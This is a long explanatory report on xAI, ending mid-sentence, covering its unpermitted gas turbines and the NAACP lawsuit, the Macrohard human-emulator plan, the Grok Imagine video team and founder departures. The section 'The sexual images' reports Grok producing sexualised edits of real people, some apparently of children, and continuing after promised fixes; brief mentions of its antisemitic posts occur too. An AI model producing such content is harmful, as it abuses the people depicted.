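xAI started running turbines in Memphis without an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues such permits there, had taken the position that portable turbines did not need one if they stayed for less than a year. In July 2025 it granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. That made part of the supply lawful from then on, but did not settle whether xAI should have had a permit from the start.

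*Engineer at Elon Musk's xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* goes too far in saying that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "declared the turbines to be illegal". In January 2026 the EPA issued a national rule for gas turbines that rejected the argument that turbines are exempt from the normal requirements for stationary equipment if they are portable. The rule badly weakened xAI's legal position, but it did not find that the company had broken the law.

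The main court case concerns Southaven, where the turbines power Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows private citizens to bring some cases against polluters. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the NAACP alleges that the companies installed turbines there without permits between August and December 2025. Together, the turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts.

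xAI had official support for its position. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would be exempt because they were both mobile and temporary. Each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. This is the closest documented parallel to Ghori's story, since xAI avoided a slow permitting process by having a regulator class industrial equipment as temporary.

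On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its view, but ruled that the court did not have to follow it. Under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted, the turbines were not "mobile sources", a category that includes vehicles. She also rejected xAI's argument that private lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional.

The judge has not decided whether xAI broke the Clean Air Act, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. But xAI has lost one of its main defences. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, though judges can set far lower penalties.

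Estimates of the pollution differ widely. Stan gives the NAACP's figure as about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* refers to more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The two figures may cover different equipment, and both are allegations.

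The Justice Department sided with xAI, asking the court to declare that the NAACP could not continue its lawsuit over the government's objection. It cited national security and the military's use of Grok. xAI separately told a federal appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting. Judge Brown's court rejected the Justice Department's request on 19 October. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls citizen lawsuits "an essential backstop" when regulators do not act, but Earthjustice helps represent the NAACP.

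Southaven residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise. They argue that the plant has lowered their home values and made life there worse, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims.

### How a human emulator works

A human emulator does without APIs and uses the same windows, menus and buttons as a person. It repeats a short cycle:

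1. The software captures an image of the screen.
2. An AI model examines the image, its instructions and its recent actions, and chooses what to do next.
3. The software turns that choice into a mouse movement, click or keystroke.
4. The screen changes, and the cycle starts again.

An emulator paying an invoice, for example, might open an email, read the amount, switch to an accounting program, type it in and click "Approve". Neither program needs a special connection to the AI. This is useful in offices with old software that has no API, or where one task involves a dozen unrelated programs.

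But a task can take hundreds of small actions, and errors add up. If an emulator gets each action right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-action task only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the figure is about 90 per cent. A good emulator must therefore also detect when the screen looks wrong and recover.

Ghori also acknowledged, eWeek reports, that customers forgot many of the small routine steps when they described their jobs. An accountant, for example, may not think to mention that a certain supplier always sends two copies of an invoice. This made automating office work slower than it sounded, and xAI still did much of its work customer by customer.

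### Why small models?

Ghori said xAI preferred small, fast models for Macrohard and was aiming for about eight times human speed. Speed matters because people will not hand over a five-minute task if the computer takes ten minutes. A small model does fewer calculations for each action, so it responds sooner and costs less to run.

If a person takes one action every two seconds, the emulator, at eight times that speed, has a quarter of a second to process the screen, choose an action and carry it out. This leaves almost no time for the long written reasoning that large models use on hard problems.

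The whole task would rarely go eight times faster, though. If an hour-long task includes 15 minutes of waiting for slow software or other people, the emulator can shorten only the other 45 minutes. The task would then take about 21 minutes, so it would be less than three times as fast.

The target of a million emulators was extremely ambitious. At eight times human speed, they could do as much work as eight million people working the same hours. If they ran day and night, they could match about 34 million people working 40-hour weeks. These figures assume that the emulators make no more mistakes than people do and that there is enough suitable work for them.

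### Renting parked Teslas

A million emulators need a great deal of computing power. Ghori said xAI was considering paying Tesla owners for the use of their cars' computers, which already have power, cooling and a network connection. He put the number of Teslas in North America at 4 million, and thought they sat idle 70 to 80 per cent of the time. On average, that gives

4 million × 0.7 = 2.8 million cars

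4 million × 0.8 = 3.2 million cars

available at once. The share is, if anything, cautious, since a car that someone drives for an hour a day is idle 96 per cent of the time. But an idle car is not necessarily one that xAI could use. Older Teslas have weaker computers than AI4, the type Tesla began fitting in 2023, and many owners would refuse. The table shows what happens if half the cars have AI4 and a quarter of their owners agree. Both shares are only illustrative.

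| | Idle 70% of the time | Idle 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 million cars | 2.8 million | 3.2 million |
| Half have AI4 | 1.4 million | 1.6 million |
| A quarter of those owners agree | 350,000 | 400,000 |

To reach a million, each of the remaining cars would have to run about three emulators.

**Memory** makes even one difficult. To produce each token of output, a language model normally has to read all its weights from memory. Basenor's *Elon Unveils Digital Optimus*, from a seller of Tesla accessories, puts AI4's memory speed at about 384 gigabytes a second. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 7 gigabytes, so the chip could produce at most

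384 ÷ 7 ≈ 55 tokens a second

or about 14 in a quarter of a second. The model must also process the screen. If a screenshot becomes 1,000 tokens, and each needs about two operations per parameter, that is 14 trillion operations. At the 100 to 150 trillion a second that Basenor gives for AI4, this takes 0.09 to 0.14 seconds and leaves time for six to nine tokens. That is roughly enough for "click here", but not for an explanation. A model ten times as large would be far too slow, and probably would not fit in the car's memory at all. So if xAI wanted to use Teslas, it had little choice but to use small models.

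**Power** is less of a problem. If the computer, its cooling and the car's other electronics draw 300 watts, a ten-hour night would use 3 kilowatt-hours, about 4 per cent of a 75-kilowatt-hour battery. That would cost around 50 cents at typical US household prices, and xAI could easily pay an owner more than that. A million cars would draw 300 megawatts, about 60 per cent of the capacity of the Southaven turbines, but xAI would not need a new power plant or an air permit because the load would be spread over the owners' driveways and garages.

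**The network** matters if the emulator's desktop runs in a data centre and the car receives it as video. At 5 megabits a second, ten hours of video comes to 22.5 gigabytes. Home Wi-Fi can usually handle that, but it would be expensive over a mobile connection. Sending each image and click would also use up part of the quarter of a second. And the owner might drive away mid-task, so the system would have to save its work constantly and be able to move it to another car.

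Before consenting, owners would want to know the price, whether the extra use could wear out the computer that helps drive their car, and who would pay for a repair. xAI's customers would have to agree too. A company may not want its payroll data to pass through a computer in a stranger's garage, even if it is encrypted.

The plan was less secret than some coverage of the interview implied. On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, Musk had described a future fleet of 100 million cars that could each contribute about a kilowatt of AI computing when idle. Ghori added the link with Macrohard and the idea of paying owners. There is no public sign that Tesla or xAI has started doing this.

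### From Macrohard to Digital Optimus

During a wider reorganisation in February 2026, xAI put co-founder Toby Pohlen in charge of Macrohard, the project Ghori had worked on, but Pohlen left within weeks. In mid-March, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that xAI had put the project on "pause".

The pause seems to have been partly a transfer to Tesla. Particle News' *musk unveils teslaxai macrohard project pairing grok with realtime digital agent* summarises earlier Business Insider reporting that xAI had halted a programme in which about 600 contractors labelled data. Managers had told staff that some of Macrohard's work and computing capacity would move to Tesla's Autopilot team, which develops driver-assistance software. Tesla was building a similar agent.

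On 11 March Musk announced that Macrohard, also called Digital Optimus, was a joint project of the two companies. The second name refers to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint 'Digital Optimus' project* describes a design with two parts:

- A Tesla model handles quick reactions. It works from the last five seconds of screen video and of keyboard and mouse actions, and runs on the AI4 chip, which Musk priced at $650.
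- Grok acts as the "master conductor/navigator". It runs mainly on Nvidia hardware in data centres and decides what the faster model should be trying to do.

Musk compared the two parts to the fast, instinctive thinking and the slow, deliberate thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the invoice example, Grok might flag the supplier's bank details for checking, while the Tesla model finds the right window and clicks through it. The division also avoids the memory problem, because the large model does not have to fit on the small chip.

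The announcement is good evidence that Ghori had described the project accurately. It confirmed the screen, keyboard and mouse, the need for speed and the use of Tesla hardware. It did not confirm his figures, and it mentioned AI4 chips without committing Tesla to using customers' cars. Musk also said the system could in principle "emulate the function of entire companies", which went far beyond anything he had demonstrated.

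The joint project was also awkward for Musk because he had written in September 2024 that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI", partly because xAI's models were too large for Tesla's car computers. Electrek argues that the project strengthens the case of the Tesla shareholders who are suing him over the founding of xAI. The two-part design is consistent with his point about model size, but not with his suggestion that Tesla did not need xAI's models.

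A product closer to Ghori's virtual employees came out on 11 August 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents AI "teammates" that sign in to a customer's usual programs, can work even in those with no good API, remember past conversations and ask for approval when they need it. Grok Bot began as an internal prototype that SpaceXAI's teams used for sales, marketing, office operations and fixing software faults. That makes Ghori's stories about AI colleagues easier to believe, although Grok Bot may not have developed from the system he worked on. The bots share a computer in the cloud, and the launch version was an early beta for paying subscribers.

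In the latest demonstration, at the start of December 2026, Musk showed "Groktimus", an agent that combines Tesla's vision technology with Grok, playing the action game *Diablo IV* live from the screen image alone. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) notes that foreign media wanted the technology verified and that they linked the event to talk of a merger between Tesla and SpaceX.

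*Diablo IV* tests fast reactions reasonably well, and Ghori had said these were central to Macrohard. But it is a poor test of office work, which depends less on speed than on entering the right amount in the right field several hundred times in a row. Mistakes in that work may also go unnoticed for weeks.

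## What did Zeeshan Patel build at xAI, and what happened to the video team after he left?

Zeeshan Patel was the first member of the team that built Grok Imagine, xAI's video generator. He left after about nine months without giving a reason or naming his next job. Around that time, version 1.0 topped an independent ranking. Several of his main colleagues left over the following months, and xAI laid off most of the team in November 2026.

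### From Nvidia to xAI

News reports call Patel a former Nvidia engineer, but a short profile on Nvidia's website, *Zeeshan Patel*, describes him as a research intern and a master's student at the University of California, Berkeley, where he had already earned a degree in computer science. So he was probably near the start of his career when xAI hired him.

Patel had unusually relevant experience. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and research, lists four papers, including one on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of video models for robotics. Ethan He, who had also worked on Cosmos, joined xAI in mid-2025. According to The Daily Star's *xAI hires Nvidia researchers for 'world model' AI development*, the Financial Times reported that xAI had recruited both men to speed up its work on "world models", AI systems that simulate an environment.

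In his post of 30 January 2026, Patel wrote that the original goal was to build a state-of-the-art video model from scratch in about three months. LatestLY quotes him as recalling "burning the 3am oil". He also said Musk personally reviewed the team's work, sometimes at early-morning meetings. The team released Grok Imagine 0.9 in October 2025 and developed it into version 1.0. Patel said people were using it to make millions of videos a day, more than with any other video model. His claim is hard to check because few companies publish comparable figures, but X gave the product a very large audience from the start.

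October was about five months after Patel arrived. Ethan He said a few engineers had built the first model in three months, which fits if he was counting from his own arrival. Reports also disagree about who led the development. LatestLY credits Patel, while Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, a podcast interview with Ethan He, introduces him as the leader. Patel himself made the more modest claim that he was the first hire.

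Storyboard18 noted that Patel gave no reason for leaving. He said only that he had started something that felt both familiar and different, and promised details later. The press does not seem to have reported where he went.

### Captions and images first

xAI has not published how Grok Imagine works, and Ethan He told Latent Space that he could not describe its method. He did call the general process "quite standard" and explained it using Cosmos. Grok Imagine probably has the same main parts, though its details may differ.

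A video generator learns from videos paired with descriptions, but videos on the internet rarely come with useful ones. Someone might post a video of mountains under the title "I'm so happy today". For Cosmos, Nvidia asked people to describe every object, character, action and line of dialogue in enough detail for a blind person to picture the scene. With enough of these descriptions, developers can train a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to write the rest.

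Developers usually train an image generator before a video generator. Images take much less computation to train on than videos, so a developer can use a billion of them, which exposes the model to a wide range of words and objects. A model trained on only ten million videos might not learn enough language to follow a user's instructions.

The data is also expensive to keep. A billion videos of 5 megabytes each take up 5 petabytes, and the compressed versions used in training take up about another 5. The podcast's hosts looked up Amazon's prices and found that 5 petabytes would cost about $100,000 a month to store and $230,000 to transfer out once. Five training runs in a month, each fetching all 10 petabytes, would bring the bill to about $2.5 million before the cost of processors. A company with its own data centres, like xAI, can avoid some of these costs.

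### Compressing the video

A ten-second video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second contains

1280 × 720 × 240 ≈ 221 million pixels

which is far too many for a Transformer to handle one by one. Developers therefore train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network with two halves. The encoder turns each small patch of video into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into pixels. Training pushes the two halves to lose as little of the picture as possible.

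One design that Ethan He described replaces a block of 8 by 8 pixels, across four frames, with a single list of numbers. The block contains 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. If the list has 16 numbers, the video shrinks to 1/48 of its original size. Combining four frames works well because neighbouring frames are usually almost identical.

Ordinary video files such as MP4s exploit the same repetition, and researchers have tried training on them directly, but the MP4 encoding proved extremely hard for Transformers to learn from. A VAE produces a smoother representation, in which a small change in the picture tends to cause a small change in the numbers.

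### From noise to a moving picture

The main part of the generator is a diffusion transformer. In training, software mixes random noise into a compressed video, and the network learns to recover the original using the caption. To make a new video, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step.

In a common version called flow matching, the mixture is

noisy value = (1 − t) × clean value + t × noise

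where t is between 0 and 1. Suppose one number in the compressed video is 0.8 and the noise is −1.2. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the mixture is −0.2. The network learns to predict the difference between the clean value and the noise, which here is 2.0. If it predicted this perfectly, it could start at −1.2, add 0.2 ten times and arrive at 0.8.

A real network cannot be that accurate at the start, because the same noise could become many different videos. It has to correct its direction as a picture emerges, so it needs more steps, typically about 100. Developers reduce the number through step distillation, training a copy of the network to reach a similar result in fewer, larger steps. Cosmos had versions that needed four or eight. Going from 100 steps to four cuts the computation by a factor of 25 if every step takes the same amount.

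Before any of this happens, a language model usually rewrites the user's request to add the setting, lighting and movement. Diffusion models follow prompts literally, so without this step "a cat" might produce a motionless cat on a white background. In Cosmos, the language model was larger than the video model, which had 7 billion parameters.

### Adding sound

Grok Imagine has generated sound along with the picture since version 0.9. Ethan He considered this one of the hardest parts. Speech is fairly similar to text, but music varies continuously, and most models that caption videos cannot process audio. Even language models that accept audio are poor at describing rhythm and tone. Developers therefore need people to help write captions that would let a deaf person work out how the music sounds.

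Timing is the other difficulty. The sound of a clap has to coincide with the hands meeting, and at 24 frames a second, an error of a quarter of a second puts it six frames out. The model must learn which pieces of audio and video belong to the same moment, and ordinary captions don't contain that information.

Ethan He believed version 0.9 was the first model of this kind in large-scale use. Google's Veo 3 had offered video with sound since May 2025, so whether he was right depends on what counts as large-scale.

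He attributed the team's speed to good colleagues, few meetings and xAI's existing computing systems. New algorithms mattered less than he thought outsiders would assume. The largest gains in quality came from finding small bugs in the data and the training software.

### What is a world model?

A world model generates video that responds to the user as it runs, whereas an ordinary video generator returns a finished clip. If the video shows a car in a city, the user could turn the wheel, see a street the model has just generated, then drive back and find the first street unchanged. Game developers could use this to create playable worlds, and robot makers could use it to let a robot practise before it operates in the real world.

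There is no agreed definition. Ethan He defined it, with a disclaimer, as video that is interactive, runs in real time and lasts a long time. Combining frames, as described above, makes long videos more manageable but slows the model's response. At 24 frames a second, four frames produced together cover 167 milliseconds. He put the acceptable delay for a spoken conversation at about 200 milliseconds, and fast games allow much less. Compressing each frame separately removes this delay but makes the sequence the Transformer has to process four times as long.

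Video length was already a problem. Five seconds of Cosmos video took 50,000 or 60,000 tokens, so at the same rate a minute would take 600,000 to 720,000, and an hour would take 36 million to 43 million.

At xAI, Ethan He led a small world-model team whose first step was a feature for extending videos. Users had been making longer films by starting each clip from the last frame of the one before, but the quality fell each time and characters' voices could change. Grok Imagine's feature uses all the earlier clips. Another feature accepts up to seven reference images of characters, objects or places, so the model can bring back a character without processing the whole film. He called this an intermediate solution and thought a full world model was a long way off. xAI had hired him and Patel with world models in mind, but their main product was a conventional video generator.

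### Version 1.0 against its rivals

Grok Imagine 1.0 came out around the time of Patel's announcement. It could turn text or an image into a video, or edit an existing video by adding, removing or replacing objects. Clips ran for up to 10 seconds in the chat apps and 15 seconds through the API, at 1280 by 720 pixels.

Grok Imagine entered the Artificial Analysis Video Arena in first place for both text-to-video and image-to-video. In this arena, people compare two videos without knowing which model made them. The results on LM Arena, a similar ranking, were closer. Grok Imagine came first in image-to-video with 1,400 points, five ahead of Google's Veo 3.1, but fourth in text-to-video with 1,362, nine behind Veo. Under the usual Elo formula, a five-point lead means that viewers would prefer the leader only about 50.7 per cent of the time.

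Price set it apart more clearly. The table uses figures from *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, which took the average waiting times from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Price per minute of video | Price of a 10-second clip | Average time to generate a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | $4.20 | $0.70 | 110 seconds |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | $4.20, without sound | $0.70 | 89 seconds |
| Google Veo 3.1 Preview | $12 | $2.00 | Not given |
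| OpenAI Sora 2 Pro | $30 | $5.00 | 448 seconds |

The price difference matters because people rarely get the video they want on the first attempt. Twenty attempts at a 10-second clip would cost $14 with Grok Imagine and $100 with Sora 2 Pro. But xAI's low price may not reflect low costs, since the company was losing billions of dollars a year and could have been selling video below cost to win customers.

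### The sexual images

While the team was preparing version 1.0, Grok's image tools were at the centre of an international scandal. From late December 2025, large numbers of X users asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed children.

Estimates of the scale depend heavily on what they include. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* refers to thousands of pornographic deepfakes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not establish how many showed real people who had not consented.

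Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. California's attorney general also began an investigation.

xAI's first important change, on 9 January, was to limit image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this made the abuse a paid feature. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. It also promised to block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal. These measures did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images after xAI had promised to deal with the problem, as *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* notes.

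When the podcast's hosts asked Ethan He about safety, he said Grok Imagine added watermarks in countries that required them and that X took down offending videos very quickly. Neither measure stops someone from making an offending image, and a watermark does little to help the person shown in it.

No evidence has emerged that the scandal caused Patel's departure. He announced it about a month after the scandal began, but he is not known to have linked the two. He worked on video, whereas most of the complaints were about edited photographs, and in his post he expressed pride in the product and thanked Musk. He might not have mentioned a disagreement in a friendly post, however, so his reasons remain unknown.

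### The team after Patel

Musk continued to support the video team after Patel left. On 11 February he made Imagine one of xAI's four main divisions, alongside the chatbot, coding and Macrohard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). But people kept leaving, including Hang Gao, who had worked on Grok Imagine and announced his exit at about the same time, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs*.

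On 12 March Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, said he had left too. Bloomberg Law also listed Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, among that week's departures. The team had lost its first hire, the head of its product and at least two other contributors in about six weeks.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora. Musk saw an opportunity and promised that the next Grok Imagine release would be "epic". "We are doubling down," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026).

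Ethan He had left xAI by the time he gave his interview later in 2026. Unlike Patel, he explained why. He wanted to do research that he could not do at xAI, especially on language models, and he said that a company's priorities can change very fast. He had also come to believe that most improvements in AI video now came from better language models. He expected the next big advance to be a "video agent", a language model that plans a film, generates the clips, checks them and edits them together.

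xAI had already released an early version called Grok Imagine Agent. The hosts tried it during the interview and asked for a one-minute video. It gave them 36 seconds.

In November 2026, SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI) laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine. That was most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* reported on 13 November that the company kept a few people to run the product and moved resources to AI coding tools and its Grok Bot agents.

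### Did the product suffer?

The early departures do not seem to have done obvious damage. The team grew considerably despite losing Patel, Zhang and the others. A few engineers had built the first version, but by November the team had at least 60 people, the number it lost that month. The company later offered longer videos, reference images and the agent, though Ethan He had started some of that work before he left.

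Progress may still have been slower than with the original team. If small bugs were the main obstacle to better quality, people who knew the data and software well would have been hard to replace. Outsiders cannot measure that effect, because competitors were improving at the same time and xAI did not publish its internal tests.

The November layoffs are a much clearer threat. Grok Imagine remained available to users, but a few maintenance staff can hardly train new models as fast as a full team, and a video model that isn't improved soon falls behind. Its lead in January was very small on one of the two rankings. It is unclear how it compared with the best rivals at the end of 2026.

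On 14 November, a day after TMTPost's report, the Grok Imagine team announced that users could create images and videos inside the main Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). This could make the tools easier to find, and it fits Ethan He's idea of a language model directing a video generator. xAI may also have made the change to keep a product going without a separate team.

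## How many founders had xAI lost by the end of January, and was that unusual?

By 31 January 2026 xAI had lost four of its twelve founders: Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin and Greg Yang. That is 33 per cent, or 36 per cent excluding Musk. Anthropic and the French company Mistral had lost none of their founders at a similar age, but OpenAI had lost a larger share, and Thinking Machines Lab lost half of its founders in less than a year. xAI's losses were high but not unusual for a young AI company, at least until the rest of Musk's co-founders left in February and March.

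### The four exits

| Founder | Left | Reason given | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | April 2024 | None | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | None widely reported | Chief scientist at Morph Labs |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | To work on AI safety | His own investment firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Lyme disease | Informal adviser to xAI |

Kosic left without an announcement. Mathews (2024), in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*, reported the move in June 2024, two months after the date on Kosic's LinkedIn profile. OpenAI, his previous employer, confirmed that he had returned, but neither he nor xAI answered questions. The timing was awkward for xAI, which was raising $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation and announced the deal about a month after he left. A slide deck for possible investors had featured him prominently as a founding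 member.

Szegedy went to a much smaller company. TWIML's *Christian Szegedy* lists him as chief scientist at Morph Labs, although its biography still calls him a co-founder "at xAI". He had worked on automated reasoning with neural networks since 2016 and co-wrote DeepMath, an early demonstration that large networks could help prove theorems.

Babuschkin gave the fullest explanation for leaving. On 13 August 2025 he wrote that it was his last day and that he wanted to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity", according to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company* (2025). His new firm, Babuschkin Ventures, would support safety research and invest in start-ups. Particle News' *Igor Babuschkin Leaves xAI to Launch AI Safety Venture* traces the idea to a dinner with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI. Musk replied,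 "We wouldn't be here without you."

Babuschkin spoke warmly of xAI, and his reported remarks do not support reading his interest in safety as a criticism of the company. Some readers took it that way because he left about five weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, but a person can want to work on safety full-time without thinking that their employer neglects it.

Only Kosic is known to have gone straight to a leading competitor. So higher pay elsewhere, a common reason given for exits from AI companies, doesn't explain most of these four departures.

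### Why the counts differed

Much of the confusion was over whether to count Musk as a founder, as Nolan did and The Next Web did not. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) referred to "twelve original co-founders", which a reader could easily take to mean twelve people besides Musk. Gizmodo avoided this by specifying that it meant the eleven founders other than Musk.

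Kosic was easy to miss because he did not publish a farewell post. Several reports also got the dates wrong. Futurism put the exits of Kosic and Szegedy after Babuschkin's, but both left before him. Someone relying on that order would think xAI still had all its founders in July 2025, when it had already lost two.

Nolan's article of 11 February 2026 listed Kosic among five founders who had left "within the past year", even though it dated his exit to mid-2024. The total of five could still be right without him, because Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu had also left by then. Yang, Babuschkin and Szegedy would be the other three, if Szegedy left after 11 February 2025.

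Some reports, such as *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, also treated Yang's move to an advisory role separately from the other exits. The table shows how much these choices affect the count.

| Exits counted | Share of 12, with Musk | Share of 11, without Musk |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 33% | 36% |
| Three, leaving out either Kosic or Yang | 25% | 27% |
| Two, leaving out both | 17% | 18% |

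The best count is that xAI had lost four founders by the end of January. This includes Kosic, who was on xAI's founding list, and Yang, who had given up his regular job. Four is 33 per cent of the founders if Musk is included and 36 per cent if he is not. The second figure is slightly more useful for judging how well xAI kept its founders, because Musk controlled the company and was very unlikely to leave it.

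### Senior managers

xAI also lost several executives in 2025. Nolan lists its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering, as well as Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X.

Mike Liberatore, the finance chief, left around the end of July after only about three months and later joined OpenAI. xAI was borrowing and raising billions of dollars that year, so it was a bad time to change finance chiefs. Robert Keele, the general counsel, left in August. He wrote that he wanted more time with his young children and acknowledged that he and Musk saw the world differently.

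Yaccarino announced her exit on 9 July, a day after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, but did not connect the two. She had joined Twitter in 2023, nearly two years before xAI bought its parent company, so her exit is better evidence about X than about the AI laboratory. Nolan reported that X still had no replacement for her in February 2026.

Counting only founders probably underestimates how much these exits disrupted xAI's management. Ghori had described just one layer of managers between Musk and the staff, and both founders and executives came from that layer.

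### Founders at other AI companies

The fairest comparison is between companies of the same age. Yang stepped down 34 months after xAI's incorporation, so the table covers each company's first 34 months. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab were younger than that in January 2026, so their figures run to the end of that month.

| Company | Started | Founders | Lost | Who left | Source |
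|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | 12 | 4 (33%) | Kosic, Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang | Mathews, Nolan |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 11 | At least 5 (45%) | Pamela Vagata (2016), Andrej Karpathy and Vicki Cheung (2017), Elon Musk and Diederik Kingma (2018) | OpenAI's launch announcement, the founders' published careers, Mathews on Musk |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | 7 | 0 | None | Anthropic's share prospectus |
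| Mistral | April 2023 | 3 | 0 | None known | Company announcements |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 3 | 1 (33%) | Daniel Gross (June 2025) | Announcement by co-founder Ilya Sutskever |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | 6 | 3 (50%) | Andrew Tulloch (October 2025), Barret Zoph and Luke Metz (January 2026) | Company and founder announcements |

OpenAI's founding team is the closest in size to xAI's. Its launch announcement named nine founding researchers and engineers, plus Sam Altman and Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI lost at least five of these eleven founders during this period, or four of ten without Musk. Trevor Blackwell, a robotics engineer, also seems to have left, which would make the total six of eleven.

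Thinking Machines Lab lost founders the fastest. xAI lost only Kosic in the first year after its public launch, while Thinking Machines lost three of its six founders in about 11 months. Zoph and Metz moved to OpenAI in mid-January, the same week Ghori's interview came out. Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more researchers were leaving, even though the company had raised about $2 billion the previous July. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) noted that Lilian Weng's exit in July 2026 brought the total to four founders within a year.

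Fortune saw the January exits as a sign of how hard it is for new laboratories to compete with established ones. That fits Thinking Machines, which lost founders to OpenAI and Meta, better than it fits xAI, where only one of the four founders who left went to an established laboratory.

Safe Superintelligence lost the same percentage of its founders as xAI, but that was only one person: Gross, the chief executive, who left for Meta after a year.

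**Anthropic** is the strongest contrast. It still counted seven co-founders in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), more than five years after the company started.

### Are these differences large enough to matter?

Chance could explain a good deal in groups this small. Suppose xAI and Anthropic were equally good at keeping founders, and four of their combined 19 founders left at random. The probability that all four would come from xAI is

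(12/19) × (11/18) × (10/17) × (9/16) ≈ 0.13

That is about one in eight, so coincidence can't be ruled out. Several departures may also have a single cause, since friends may leave together and one exit can make colleagues reconsider their own plans.

Companies also use the title of founder differently. xAI gave it to everyone on its launch team, and Mathews described Kosic as a "founding engineer" and one of the first 11 employees. Mistral has three founders who run the company, but it also called some early supporters "co-founding advisers". Lists of Anthropic's founders vary too. Contrary Research includes Benjamin Mann, whom some other lists leave out, but Mann still works at Anthropic, so the number of exits is zero either way.

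Anthropic's founders also have formal power. Under the plan in its prospectus, a company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust elects a majority of the directors, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had left. Each departure therefore weakens the founders' control as a group. Musk's co-founders had much less power to lose, because he had the final say at xAI.

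This voting plan dates from 2026, so it can't explain why Anthropic's founders stayed in the early years. A better explanation may be that most of them had worked together at OpenAI and left it as a group. Musk recruited his team from several employers, and its members had less shared history.

xAI lost a third of its founders in under three years, a worse record than that of the most stable AI companies, but the comparison does not show that xAI had an exceptional problem.

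### How well do AI companies keep their staff?

Data on ordinary employees covers far more people than data on founders, but most of it leaves out xAI. The most recent large analysis comes from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives Zeki's results for four companies, but not xAI.

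Zeki calculated that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. If two companies with 100 employees each lose ten in a year, they have the same attrition. But if one hires 20 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 2 and 20.

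Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. A company's growth equals its hires minus its departures, so

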